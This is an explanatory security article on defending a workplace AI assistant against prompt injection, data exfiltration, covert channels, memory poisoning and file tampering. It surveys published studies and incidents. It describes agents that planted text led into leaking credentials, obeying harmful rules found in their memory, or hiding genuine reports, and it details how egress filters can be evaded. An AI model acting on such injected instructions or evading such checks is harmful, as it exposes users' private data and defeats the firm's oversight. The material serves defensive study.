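The order of a program's steps can determine whether an action is allowed, even when untrusted code has no influence on that action. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a program that calls an untrusted component to print "The program has started" and then writes to a file. Under Abadi and Fournet's rule, the system blocks the write, but it would allow the write if that step came first. The paper proposes counting only the code that influenced an action when deciding whether to allow it. That is feasible when a system can trace values through a program, but it is much harder in a language model, so a cautious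 system has to count everything in the prompt.

Labels that record how secret data is and how far its source is trusted are one way to carry out the intersection rule. The restrictions accumulate over a long session, an effect called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures this effect in simulated groups of agents. The way the agents were connected and the tools they could use greatly affected how much usefulness they lost, but better design alone could not fully prevent the loss.

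*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call. With an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% across sessions. None of the 34 attack calls got past a policy that used the remaining labels. This is encouraging, but 34 calls is a small test, and any influence the method misses could let an attack through.

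Siu and colleagues would relax the rule for instructions that serve the user's task. For example, an agent asked to follow a recipe may obey "bake at 350°F" even though a stranger wrote it, but may not obey an instruction to email out all the user's data. This exception suits help files, but it requires the system to determine whether an action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat that decision as an ideal function that real systems can only approximate.

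Even a perfect judge may not be enough. In another of their examples, a recipe page includes an instruction about which of the user's payment methods the agent should use. They call this a violation, although paying for the ingredients serves the task. Their combined formula checks sources but accepts a stranger's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow this one. The intersection rule would block it because the recipe's author has no right to spend the user's money.

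The strict rule need not limit an assistant much if it only answers questions. *Conflux* applies the intersection to actions with outside effects and uses separate checks for reading and for messages, but a firm could apply the same idea to reading by giving every author of a help file, including the printer's manufacturer, the right to read the help folder. The assistant could then keep reading help files whatever it had already read, but it could no longer open the payroll once the manufacturer's manual was in the prompt. The rule is much more limiting for an assistant that has to act on what it reads.

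The rule can also be too lenient, because it depends on an accurate record of authorship. If the manager pastes a forum answer into a help file and the computer records only the manager as the author, the rule doesn't account for the stranger who wrote the answer. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume this doesn't happen when they prove their guarantee. They have little practical evidence so far, because the benchmark runs available to them involved only reading and so could not test whether the system blocks harmful actions. The rule also doesn't stop a colleague from misusing rights they already have.

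### What agent frameworks check

An agent framework is a library of ready-made code for connecting a model to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The study looked at whether anything checks the values in a model's tool call before the tool runs, and refuses the call if those values are not authorized.

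All three limit which tools an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this a "capability gate", although it is not a capability in Hardy's sense. By default, none checks the values passed to a tool beyond their type. They may check that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but an account number can pass that check and still belong to the wrong account. Developers can address this gap in the defaults by adding their own checks or asking a person to approve a call.

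Mellafe Zuvic tested the consequences by giving LangChain a fixed request, in place of a compromised model's output, to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The default code carried out the request on a simulated payment system. A companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic then put a control called ScopeGate between the model and the tools. ScopeGate checks that the tool is on a list, that restricted values such as account numbers are ones the operator approved, and that payments are within a limit. Some tools also need a key that guards against repeated requests. ScopeGate refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error. It refused the payout change because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

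| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the checks | None allowed |
| 40 rounds against an attacking model that saw the reasons for each refusal | 29 unauthorized requests, none allowed |
| 10 attempts to get a payment agent to change a payout account | 10 unauthorized requests, none allowed |
| 10 legitimate requests | None refused |

The first three results are good evidence that a fixed list of approved accounts works when the attacker cannot edit it. The last is weak evidence that ScopeGate rarely blocks legitimate requests. If it wrongly refused 20% of them, it would still allow all ten in the test about one time in nine. Mellafe Zuvic also designed the control and the tests.

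The study separately measured how often 27 models would attempt an unauthorized call when an attacker presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A company may well choose a cheaper model for a help assistant that answers hundreds of routine questions a day.

ScopeGate checks the values in a tool call, but not whose request the assistant is carrying out. A refund to an approved account that stays below the limit passes the check whether the request came from the manager or from a stranger's email. Checking the values greatly reduces what an attacker can do, but the requests it allows can still come from the wrong person.

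This information can also be lost between systems. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The agent gets a credential that allows it to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing enforces the restriction to Alice. Wei and Xiong also cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which offered tools without any authentication.

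*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a better starting point, in which the harness treats every tool call as an untrusted request and looks up the call's authority outside the conversation, where text from a help file cannot change it.

### From one file to other computers

A single badly chosen permission can expose more than one file, because some files give access to other systems. A reach graph makes this visible. Each point is something an attacker might want, and a link from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second. The assistant's reach is everything it can get to by following links. A simplified graph for the manager's laptop has these links:

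- Assistant → help files
- Assistant → payroll spreadsheet
- Assistant → its own settings and memory
- Assistant → login key → firm's server
- Firm's server → customer database
- Firm's server → backups
- Assistant → browser profile → webmail

The assistant can reach nine things besides itself, five of them on the laptop. If the manager removes its link to the login key, the assistant loses the key, the server, the customer database and the backups, leaving five of the nine. Removing its link to the payroll spreadsheet instead would protect only the spreadsheet, leaving eight.

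These counts apply when the key is the only way to reach the server. If the manager has also saved the server's password in the browser, the graph has another link, from the browser profile to the server, and removing the link to the key protects only the key.

| Links removed | Reachable in the first graph | Reachable if the browser also holds the server password |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
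| Assistant → payroll spreadsheet | 8 | 8 |
| Assistant → browser profile | 7 | 7 |
| Assistant → login key | 5 | 8 |
| Assistant → login key and assistant → browser profile | 3 | 3 |

Minimum cut is the standard problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates an attacker from a target. *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing compromised agents while others keep working, uses a minimum cut on a graph in which each credential is a separate point linked to everything it opens.

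A count doesn't reflect that the backups matter more than the printer manual. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage its compromise could do, and limits the total weight. A firm could do the same with this graph, as long as the login key's weight includes everything on the server.

Read-only access would not help much here. The assistant only needs to read the login key to log in to the server, where it may be able to change the customer database. Even if the manager made every file on the laptop read-only for the assistant, it could still reach all nine things.

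*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents avoid holding long-lived secrets and instead get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. This removes the link to the server only if the service refuses requests that the task doesn't need. A help assistant has no reason to log in to the server, so the service should never give it a credential for that. If the service grants every request, a compromised assistant can still log in.

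*Delegation Without Trust* lists the reuse of stolen credentials from another place as a separate threat. If an attacker has already copied the login key, the server stays exposed until the firm cancels the key on the server, even if the firm cuts the assistant's access to the file or switches off the laptop.

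## How confidential files are read and sent out

For a confidential file to be disclosed through the assistant, the assistant must read it and the contents must then reach somebody who isn't entitled to them. If the assistant on the office manager's laptop opens the payroll spreadsheet while looking for the help file on address labels, it has read a file it shouldn't have, but no outsider has learned a salary yet. File permissions can stop the assistant from reading the file, but keeping the contents from getting out requires controlling *egress*, which is any path by which data leaves the host.

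Many assistants use a model that runs on a provider's servers. When one of these assistants reads a file, the harness puts the contents into the prompt, which sends them off the laptop. A firm may have a contract that covers this and not regard it as a disclosure. The assistant can't work with every network connection closed, because it has to reach the provider.

Some disclosures need no network. If the assistant on the shared computer answers the trainee's question about salaries, the trainee reads them off the screen. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) begins its list of possible leaks with a program that has memory, which can collect one caller's data and give it to another. An assistant that notes down salaries while helping the manager can repeat them to the trainee a week later without reopening the payroll spreadsheet, so checking the trainee's rights before opening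 the file doesn't prevent the leak. Lampson's remedy was to require that such a program keep nothing between calls. A shared assistant could come close to this by keeping a separate memory for each user.

A compromised assistant could also copy the salaries into a help file on the shared drive, where any colleague with read access to the folder can find them.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data by prompt injection: the assistant can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate outward. The assistant on the manager's laptop meets all three. The laptop holds the payroll, outsiders wrote some of the help files, and nothing limits which addresses the assistant contacts. Even a single tool can meet all three conditions, as in Willison's example of a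 connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read bug reports that anyone may file, open private code, and send that code out in a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a program.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that only detect attacks, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

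Removing the assistant's access to private data is the most thorough option. An assistant that can open only the help folder can't send out the payroll, even if an attacker controls it. The attacker could still get the help files, the manager's questions and anything in the assistant's memory.

Keeping out untrusted content is much harder. After researchers demonstrated a theft of login tokens, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, replied to them by recommending that users connect only to tools that access trusted content. Willison, who includes the reply in his collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, doubts that this is practical because hostile text can enter in so many ways.

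Malicious instructions can reach an assistant through a trusted person. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud login credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to catch departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the credentials from being sent. Keeping out untrusted content also doesn't help once an attacker controls the assistant, for example through a malicious plugin, because the attacker then needs only the private data and a way to send it.

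Willison thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove. Without it, an outsider receives nothing, but the trainee at the shared computer can still read the salaries on the screen.

A compromised assistant can alter files even when it has no way to send data out. For example, it can replace an employee's bank account number in the payroll spreadsheet while the laptop is offline, and the firm will send the money to the new account on payday. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* covers this case by widening Willison's third condition to "change state or communicate externally". Under Meta's rule, an agent that can't reliably detect injections should meet no more than two of the three conditions in any one session.

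Fully removing any one condition is therefore enough to stop an outsider from stealing data by injection. However, developers have often believed they had closed a channel that was still open.

### What leaked in tests

Comet, made by Perplexity, is a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages, follows links and fills in forms for the user. Like most browsers, it can also display files stored on the computer, using addresses that begin with file://. In an ordinary browser this is fairly safe because the user has to ask for the file. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test in which Comet's agent opened such addresses because of text in a calendar invitation.

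The researchers sent the invitation from one account they controlled to another, and asked Comet to accept the meeting. The agent searched the computer's folders, opened a file of dummy credentials and loaded an outside web page with the credentials in its address. A browser sends the page's address to the website when it loads a page, so the site's owner received the credentials. Comet displayed a warning after the data had gone in one version of the test, and no warning in another version that ran in the background.

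Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed the program's code so that the agent can't open file:// addresses, although the user still can. The first patch, in January 2026, missed one form of these addresses. After a second patch, Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that the attack no longer worked. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often.

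The test doesn't show how often a first attempt would have succeeded, because the researchers kept revising the invitation until it worked reliably, but an attacker could rehearse in the same way. Perplexity's repair is good because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack, but it covers only files on the computer. Comet still has to load outside pages, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to send out anything it can read online, such as the user's webmail.

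Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, started with tighter limits. It ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which could access the folder the user had connected but not the user's other documents. The virtual machine also blocked connections to most of the internet. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that it could still leak files. The testers connected a folder of confidential real-estate documents and gave Cowork another document with hidden instructions. Without asking for approval, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The main test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route in a second test.

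The virtual machine allowed the upload because Cowork needs a connection to Anthropic to work. The filter checked that the data was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive it. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had found this weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic has since put a stricter filter inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine, so an upload with somebody else's key fails. Anthropic's servers couldn't easily make this check themselves, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer's program. Anthropic's engineers now treat each entry in a list of allowed domains as permission to use every function available at that address, whereas they used to think of the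 list as a filter on destinations.

The Comet and Cowork tests showed that data could leave, but did not measure how often. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for an assistant the researchers built around a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the assistant automatically put the page's title, description and text into the prompt. The researchers planted an instruction in one of four parts of the page, served the page either directly or through a redirect, and told the model to send a secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

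The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those cases the answer to the user looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server. The server received requests in 238 of the 240 runs that involved the whole secret and in 185 of the 240 that involved pieces. A run counted as soon as one request arrived, so the attacker may not have received every piece in all 185.

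These rates are weak evidence about current commercial assistants. The model is small, and its instructions barely discouraged it. The secret was already in its prompt, so the experiment measured only sending, not reading. The researchers tested no product, so there was no vendor to respond. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models might do worse because they follow instructions better, but the system cards from 2026 suggest the opposite.

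The comparison of defences is more useful. It used 30 runs for each defence, with the whole secret and an instruction in the body of the page.

| Defence | Model tried to contact the attacker | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
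| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

With the list of allowed domains, the model tried to contact the attacker every time, but every attempt failed because the check ran outside the model. The block on suspicious addresses did equally well, but it looked for words such as "steal" and "collect", which a careful attacker would avoid. The last two rows are hard to interpret because the model produced oddly few requests, even though both filters inspect requests only after the model has produced them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known. Since no request reached that filter, the experiment didn't really test it.

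### Closing the outward channel

The simplest egress control is to give the assistant no network access. This suits a help assistant whose model runs on the laptop. If the model runs elsewhere, the harness can keep its connection to the model while the commands the assistant runs have no network access.

A setting meant to block outgoing traffic can fail, so it is worth testing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a Claude Code setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic instead allowed all of it. An update on 26 November 2025 fixed the problem.

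Other programs can also send data out for the assistant. Chat programs such as Telegram and Slack load previews of links in messages, and PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click. An assistant that replies through one of these programs can therefore leak data through a link that nobody clicks. In May 2026 Willison described a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the message, loading its images could send data to an outside website.

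A firm's network monitoring can't detect a leak that never crosses the firm's network. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes such a leak in ChatGPT's research agent. A hostile email could make the agent send personal details from an inbox to an attacker, and the researchers who found the flaw said it left no network evidence for the business customer to detect.

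For an assistant that needs some internet access, the usual compromise is a list of allowed destinations. The list has to stay accurate. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list of trusted image sources, so researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, where anyone can also create a form that records whatever is sent to it. An attacker's form could therefore collect other people's email until Superhuman fixed the problem. Willison describes both cases. A help assistant's list may need only one entry, the address of the model.

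Redirects are another weakness of lists of approved sites. Many respectable websites redirect some requests to other sites, so a filter that checks only the first address may let data reach a site that isn't on the list. The filter needs to check each address, including redirects, before any request goes to it.

OpenAI's agent may automatically load a web address only if that exact address is already known to be public, which is a narrower test than whether the website is trustworthy. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate program, with no access to users' conversations, collects the public addresses. An address containing a user's salary is unlikely to be among them. If an address doesn't match, the agent has to look for another source or the user has to approve the request. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds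 that the user can see what information would be sent before approving it. The address check protects only against leaks through the address. The page itself may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

A filter can also scan outgoing requests for secrets. A key in a standard format is easy to recognise, but the same key is much harder to recognise after a program has encoded it or split it up. The filter in *Silent Egress* looked for random-looking values using Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a text are. It blocked values longer than 10 characters that scored above 4 bits per character. A value of *n* characters can't score above log₂ *n*, so the filter misses any piece of a key that is 16 characters or fewer. It also misses keys of any length written in hexadecimal, which uses only 16 symbols. Lowering the threshold would catch more keys, but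 would also block more harmless order numbers and page codes. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing several requests with one another to detect a split secret.

Secrets can still get out when a scanner and a list of allowed addresses are used together. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) reports that 2 of 74 attacks succeeded in tests of a containment system called ZTAC, both by encoding a secret in traffic to an allowed address.

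*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to remove data hidden in an assistant's outgoing messages, and measures how much information can still get through. The data may be hidden in places such as invisible characters, the order of items in a message or the finest details of an image. In tests of 15 hiding methods, the monitor reduced the remaining capacity to zero on every channel except the average brightness of images, where it could limit the capacity but not eliminate it without ruining the picture. These results apply only to the methods tested, and a new method might get more information through.

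### How much fits through a permitted channel

A 32-byte key, a common length in cryptography, is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits easily in one web address. If the assistant is allowed to contact a website that the attacker can monitor, and nothing checks the full address, the attacker can steal the key with a single request.

Now suppose the assistant can't write its own addresses and may only open one of 16 permitted links. If the attacker can see which link it opens, the choice distinguishes between 16 possibilities, and so carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. More generally, *n* choices among *k* links carry

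*n* × log₂ *k* bits.

The key therefore takes 256 ÷ 4 = 64 choices. A 20,000-byte spreadsheet would take 40,000, which somebody would probably notice. Five choices are enough to reveal an employee's salary, because any whole number below 1,048,576 fits in 20 bits.

This kind of leak has occurred in a test of a real product. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This prevented the model from writing stolen data into an address, but it could still reveal data by which links it chose. As Willison (2026) reported in July, the researcher Ayush Paul used those choices to learn a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow links found on pages it had opened.

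OpenAI's rule about public addresses leaves a similar channel, because choosing among public addresses also conveys information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this, and suggests that the agent should not visit the same address twice in one session. If the assistant has 16 links and may open each at most once, in any order, and stop at any point, there are about *e* × 16!, or 5.7 × 10¹³, possible sequences. That corresponds to just under 46 bits, not counting any information in the timing of the visits. An attacker could get two salaries in one session, but not the 256-bit key. The limit is much looser if the permitted sites have thousands of pages, and it resets with every session.

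### The confinement problem

Lampson described the *confinement problem* in 1973. A customer runs a program that somebody else owns and has to give it some data. The problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to its owner or anyone else. For the manager's laptop, the manager is the customer, the assistant is the program, and the attacker takes the owner's place.

Lampson sorted leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are places where the program can write something for another program to read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are messages the program is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, because the program can encode data in it and the program's owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. Covert channels were never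 meant for communication. For example, a program can encode a message by varying how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read the message by observing how the computer slows down.

Total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program, would stop these leaks. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak something. A milder rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined or is trusted not to leak. The link previews and the images in Copilot Cowork's emails broke this rule, because the program that displayed the message could contact outside websites, and anyone could make it do so by putting the right address in a message.

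Lampson also proposed that the customer, rather than the program, should determine everything that goes into a permitted channel. A customer could work out the bill in advance from published prices, so the program couldn't influence it. A web assistant comes close to this if it opens only addresses that the user has typed. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant can't compose the address but can still choose it, and that choice leaks some information.

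Almost any useful channel can leak some information. If a recipient can distinguish *k* outcomes and the assistant influences which one occurs, each use of the channel can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. The capacity is zero only if one outcome is possible, whatever the assistant has read. An assistant that searches the web must be able to search for different things, so its designers can limit the capacity but not remove it.

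Lampson suggests limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. A limit of 40 bits would protect a 256-bit key very well, since the attacker would still have to guess the other 216 bits. It would not protect the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the firm plans to dismiss a particular employee, because that answer takes only one bit.

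If nothing the assistant has read depends on a login key, nothing it sends can reveal the key, even over an unlimited connection. Anthropic similarly says that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, the model itself or an attacker. Lampson's cautious customer likewise gives a program access only to the data it needs. Copies of the key need the same protection, including any in old conversation records or notes in the assistant's memory.

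Blocking the help assistant from confidential files barely limits it, because it needs only the help files. An assistant that answers employees' questions about their pay must read confidential figures, so its designers need to control where its answers can go, for instance with labels that prevent it from contacting outside websites once it has read the payroll.

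## How files are altered, and how the damage is found and undone

When a compromised assistant changes a file, the amount of harm depends on who or what relies on the file afterwards. This may be a person, another program or the assistant itself, and the harm may come weeks later.

| Alteration | Who trusts the file | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| A different bank account number in the payroll spreadsheet | Whoever pays the salaries | On the next payday |
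| A false step in a help file | Staff who read it, and any assistant that answers from it | When somebody next asks about that topic |
| A new line in the assistant's settings or memory | The assistant | In a later session, often only when a related topic comes up |
| A planted file in a place where another program looks for code or instructions | That other program | When the program next starts or opens the file |

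### Changed records and planted files

Criminals already change payroll records without AI. Microsoft reports that a group it calls Storm-2657 took over employees' accounts at American universities in the first half of 2025 and redirected their salaries. Workday, the online personnel service that held the records, sends an email when bank details change. The group created mailbox rules that deleted these emails, but the changes still appeared in Workday's log.

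The attackers controlled the mailboxes that received the warnings, but Workday kept the log. The manager's payroll is a spreadsheet with no such log, and a compromised assistant may be able to reach the manager's webmail through the browser profile. Any warning should therefore go to the employee whose details changed. The Record quoted a Workday spokesperson who recommended "extra steps around sensitive changes like payroll". A small firm could compare each month's account numbers with the previous month's and phone any employee whose account number has changed. This works whichever program made the change, as long as the assistant can't edit the older list.

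A planted file does its damage through another program. For example, a command-line shell, the program behind a terminal window, runs the commands in its start-up file every time it opens. If a compromised assistant adds a command there, the shell will run it under the manager's account, even if the manager has since deleted the assistant. A file planted on the shared drive could run on a colleague's computer, with the colleague's rights.

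*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes work by researchers at Cisco, who showed that a malicious software package could change both Claude Code's memory files and one of its hooks, a command that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes affected every project and survived a restart. Anthropic blocked this attack in version 2.1.50.

### False documents in a workplace assistant

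*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested false documents on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from a company's shared files. The attacker was an employee who could add a file to the shared drive. In an invented firm, a saleswoman wrote a report saying jacket sales had fallen, while her manager's genuine report showed they had risen.

The false report alone did not work, because Copilot presented both versions with links to both files, and a director would probably have noticed the conflict. The researchers then added a sentence giving the false report priority over other documents, and Copilot left out the genuine figures. Another sentence made Copilot leave out the link to its source. When they marked the false report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer any questions about jacket sales, although the genuine report was still there.

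A false report took between 74 seconds and about 7 minutes to change Copilot's answers, depending on how many files the drive held. After the researchers deleted the report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds, because it answers from an index that it updates periodically. Copies of the false answer can last much longer. If a colleague pastes it into a new report, Copilot may later use that report as a source, even after the saleswoman deletes the original.

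RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that these attacks could work, but not how often, and they tested the 2024 version of Copilot. Microsoft (2026) has since added protections against prompt injection, and reports that several behaviours described earlier no longer occur.

The director in the experiment had some protection because a genuine report existed. But a help folder may hold only one file about expense claims, so if the assistant changes the address in it, neither the staff nor the assistant will see a conflicting version.

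### False memories

Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or instruction into an assistant's stored memory. Some businesses already try it for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, mostly behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button also asked the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

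Chu's survey had found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, have since built one, called MPBench. They identify four ways in which outside text gets into memory:

- The text tells the agent to save something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to keep anything useful.
- The agent saves a summary when a conversation ends or grows too long.
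- The agent turns a finished task into a stored procedure for next time.

They also list nine weaknesses that leave these routes open, including vague instructions about what to save, summaries that mix trusted and untrusted sources, and the lack of any check before the agent saves an entry.

MPBench contains 3,240 attacks. In each, the agent encounters planted text during an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email. The researchers then check whether the text has put a false entry in the agent's memory. If it has, they ask a related question in a new session to see whether the entry affects what the agent says or does. A separate language model judges the results. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

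| Planted text | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw used it later | HERMES stored it | HERMES used it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Instruction that takes effect after a likely reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives summarising | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact with no instruction | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
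| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Task that becomes a stored procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The "used it later" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the entry. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an attack about a 5% chance of succeeding from start to finish against OpenClaw and 43% against HERMES. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when it calls a search tool. Designers can't remove this risk without losing some of the usefulness of a good memory.

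False facts are the most worrying category in the table for a help assistant. HERMES stored nearly two-thirds of them, and the text contained no instruction that a detector might recognise. Dash and colleagues tried four injection detectors on the attacks. The best caught 84% of those with telltale wording but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks made little difference overall. Dash and colleagues recommend setting stricter rules about what an agent may save, recording where each entry came from, and checking entries before the agent uses them.

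Both agents used the same model, so the exact rates may not apply to other agents. For email, chat and web pages, the researchers also put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of letting the agent retrieve it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models with attack text improved by an automated search. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about things like the user's preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. An optimised warning in the prompt cut GPT-5.5's 99.8% to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when the attackers adapted their text to the warning.

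A false memory may have no visible effect for a long time. In the tests of agents' actions, models that had the memory in their prompt acted on it in 60–89% of cases when the new task was on a related topic, but in 6–17% when it wasn't. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes planted memories that do nothing until the user discusses a subject such as finance or health, and then cause the agent to send out private data.

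An attacker who already controls the assistant can write to the memory file directly instead of persuading the assistant to save something. Gadgil and colleagues tested the effect by putting harmful rules into the instruction files and notes of Claude Code and Codex, then giving the assistants ordinary programming tasks, with ten runs for each combination. One rule required every new program file to include code that reads the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in eight runs and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another rule, to install an outdated software package with known flaws, looked more like routine work. Opus 4.7 followed it in nine runs and GPT-5.5 in eight.

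The researchers also ran several sessions in a row. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule about the login key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The first session had left the harmful code in a project file, and finding it there made the assistant less suspicious. Opus 4.7 refused every time but never removed the rule, so a weaker model could still have obeyed it later. GPT-5.2 always removed it. Ten runs are too few for precise rates.

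### Why a small change can be worse than a deletion

If the assistant deletes the payroll spreadsheet, somebody will notice by payday and restore a copy. If it replaces one account number with the attacker's, the change is harder to notice because the spreadsheet opens as usual, the totals are still right and the bank makes the payment. A check for mistyped numbers won't catch the change, because the attacker's account number is valid. Until someone notices, the false number spreads to the payment records and every new backup.

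*Practical Defenses Against Storage Jamming* describes attacks that put false values into shared data. The values spread whenever authorized users read and reuse them, and the changes can be too small for a practical audit to detect. Deletion is still worse if the firm has no other copy.

A correct-looking answer is no evidence that the files behind it are intact. Opus 4.7 did its programming tasks properly while the harmful rule stayed in its instructions. A test question can also miss the altered part. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, false memories affected at most 6% of conversations on unrelated topics. The manager could therefore ask about address labels and get a perfect answer while a false memory about expense claims went unnoticed. Even an answer based on a false memory can look right, because the model may follow the memory while also doing what the user asked. The only reliable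 test is to compare the files with a trustworthy copy.

### Finding a change

For help files, the comparison can be automatic. A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The firm can record a hash for each of the 400 help files and have a program outside the assistant check the files against these hashes every day. The list of hashes must be stored where the manager's account can't change it, or the assistant could update it to match the altered files.

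A digital signature also shows who approved a file. The signing key has to stay off the laptop, because otherwise a compromised assistant could sign its own changes. Neither method detects a file that was already false when somebody approved it. A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an outdated version that the firm once signed. Both methods suit help files, which seldom change, but are less useful for the payroll or the assistant's memory, where a new hash may only reflect a legitimate update.

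A log can show when a file changed and which program changed it, provided the attacker can't rewrite the log. One protection is to chain the entries together. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is a hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Each value depends on the one before, so altering an old entry makes every later value wrong. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the firm needs to copy the latest value to another computer regularly. Only the entries up to the last copy are safe. The log also can't show whether a change was legitimate. If the assistant edits the payroll by running the manager's spreadsheet program, the entry looks like the manager's own work.

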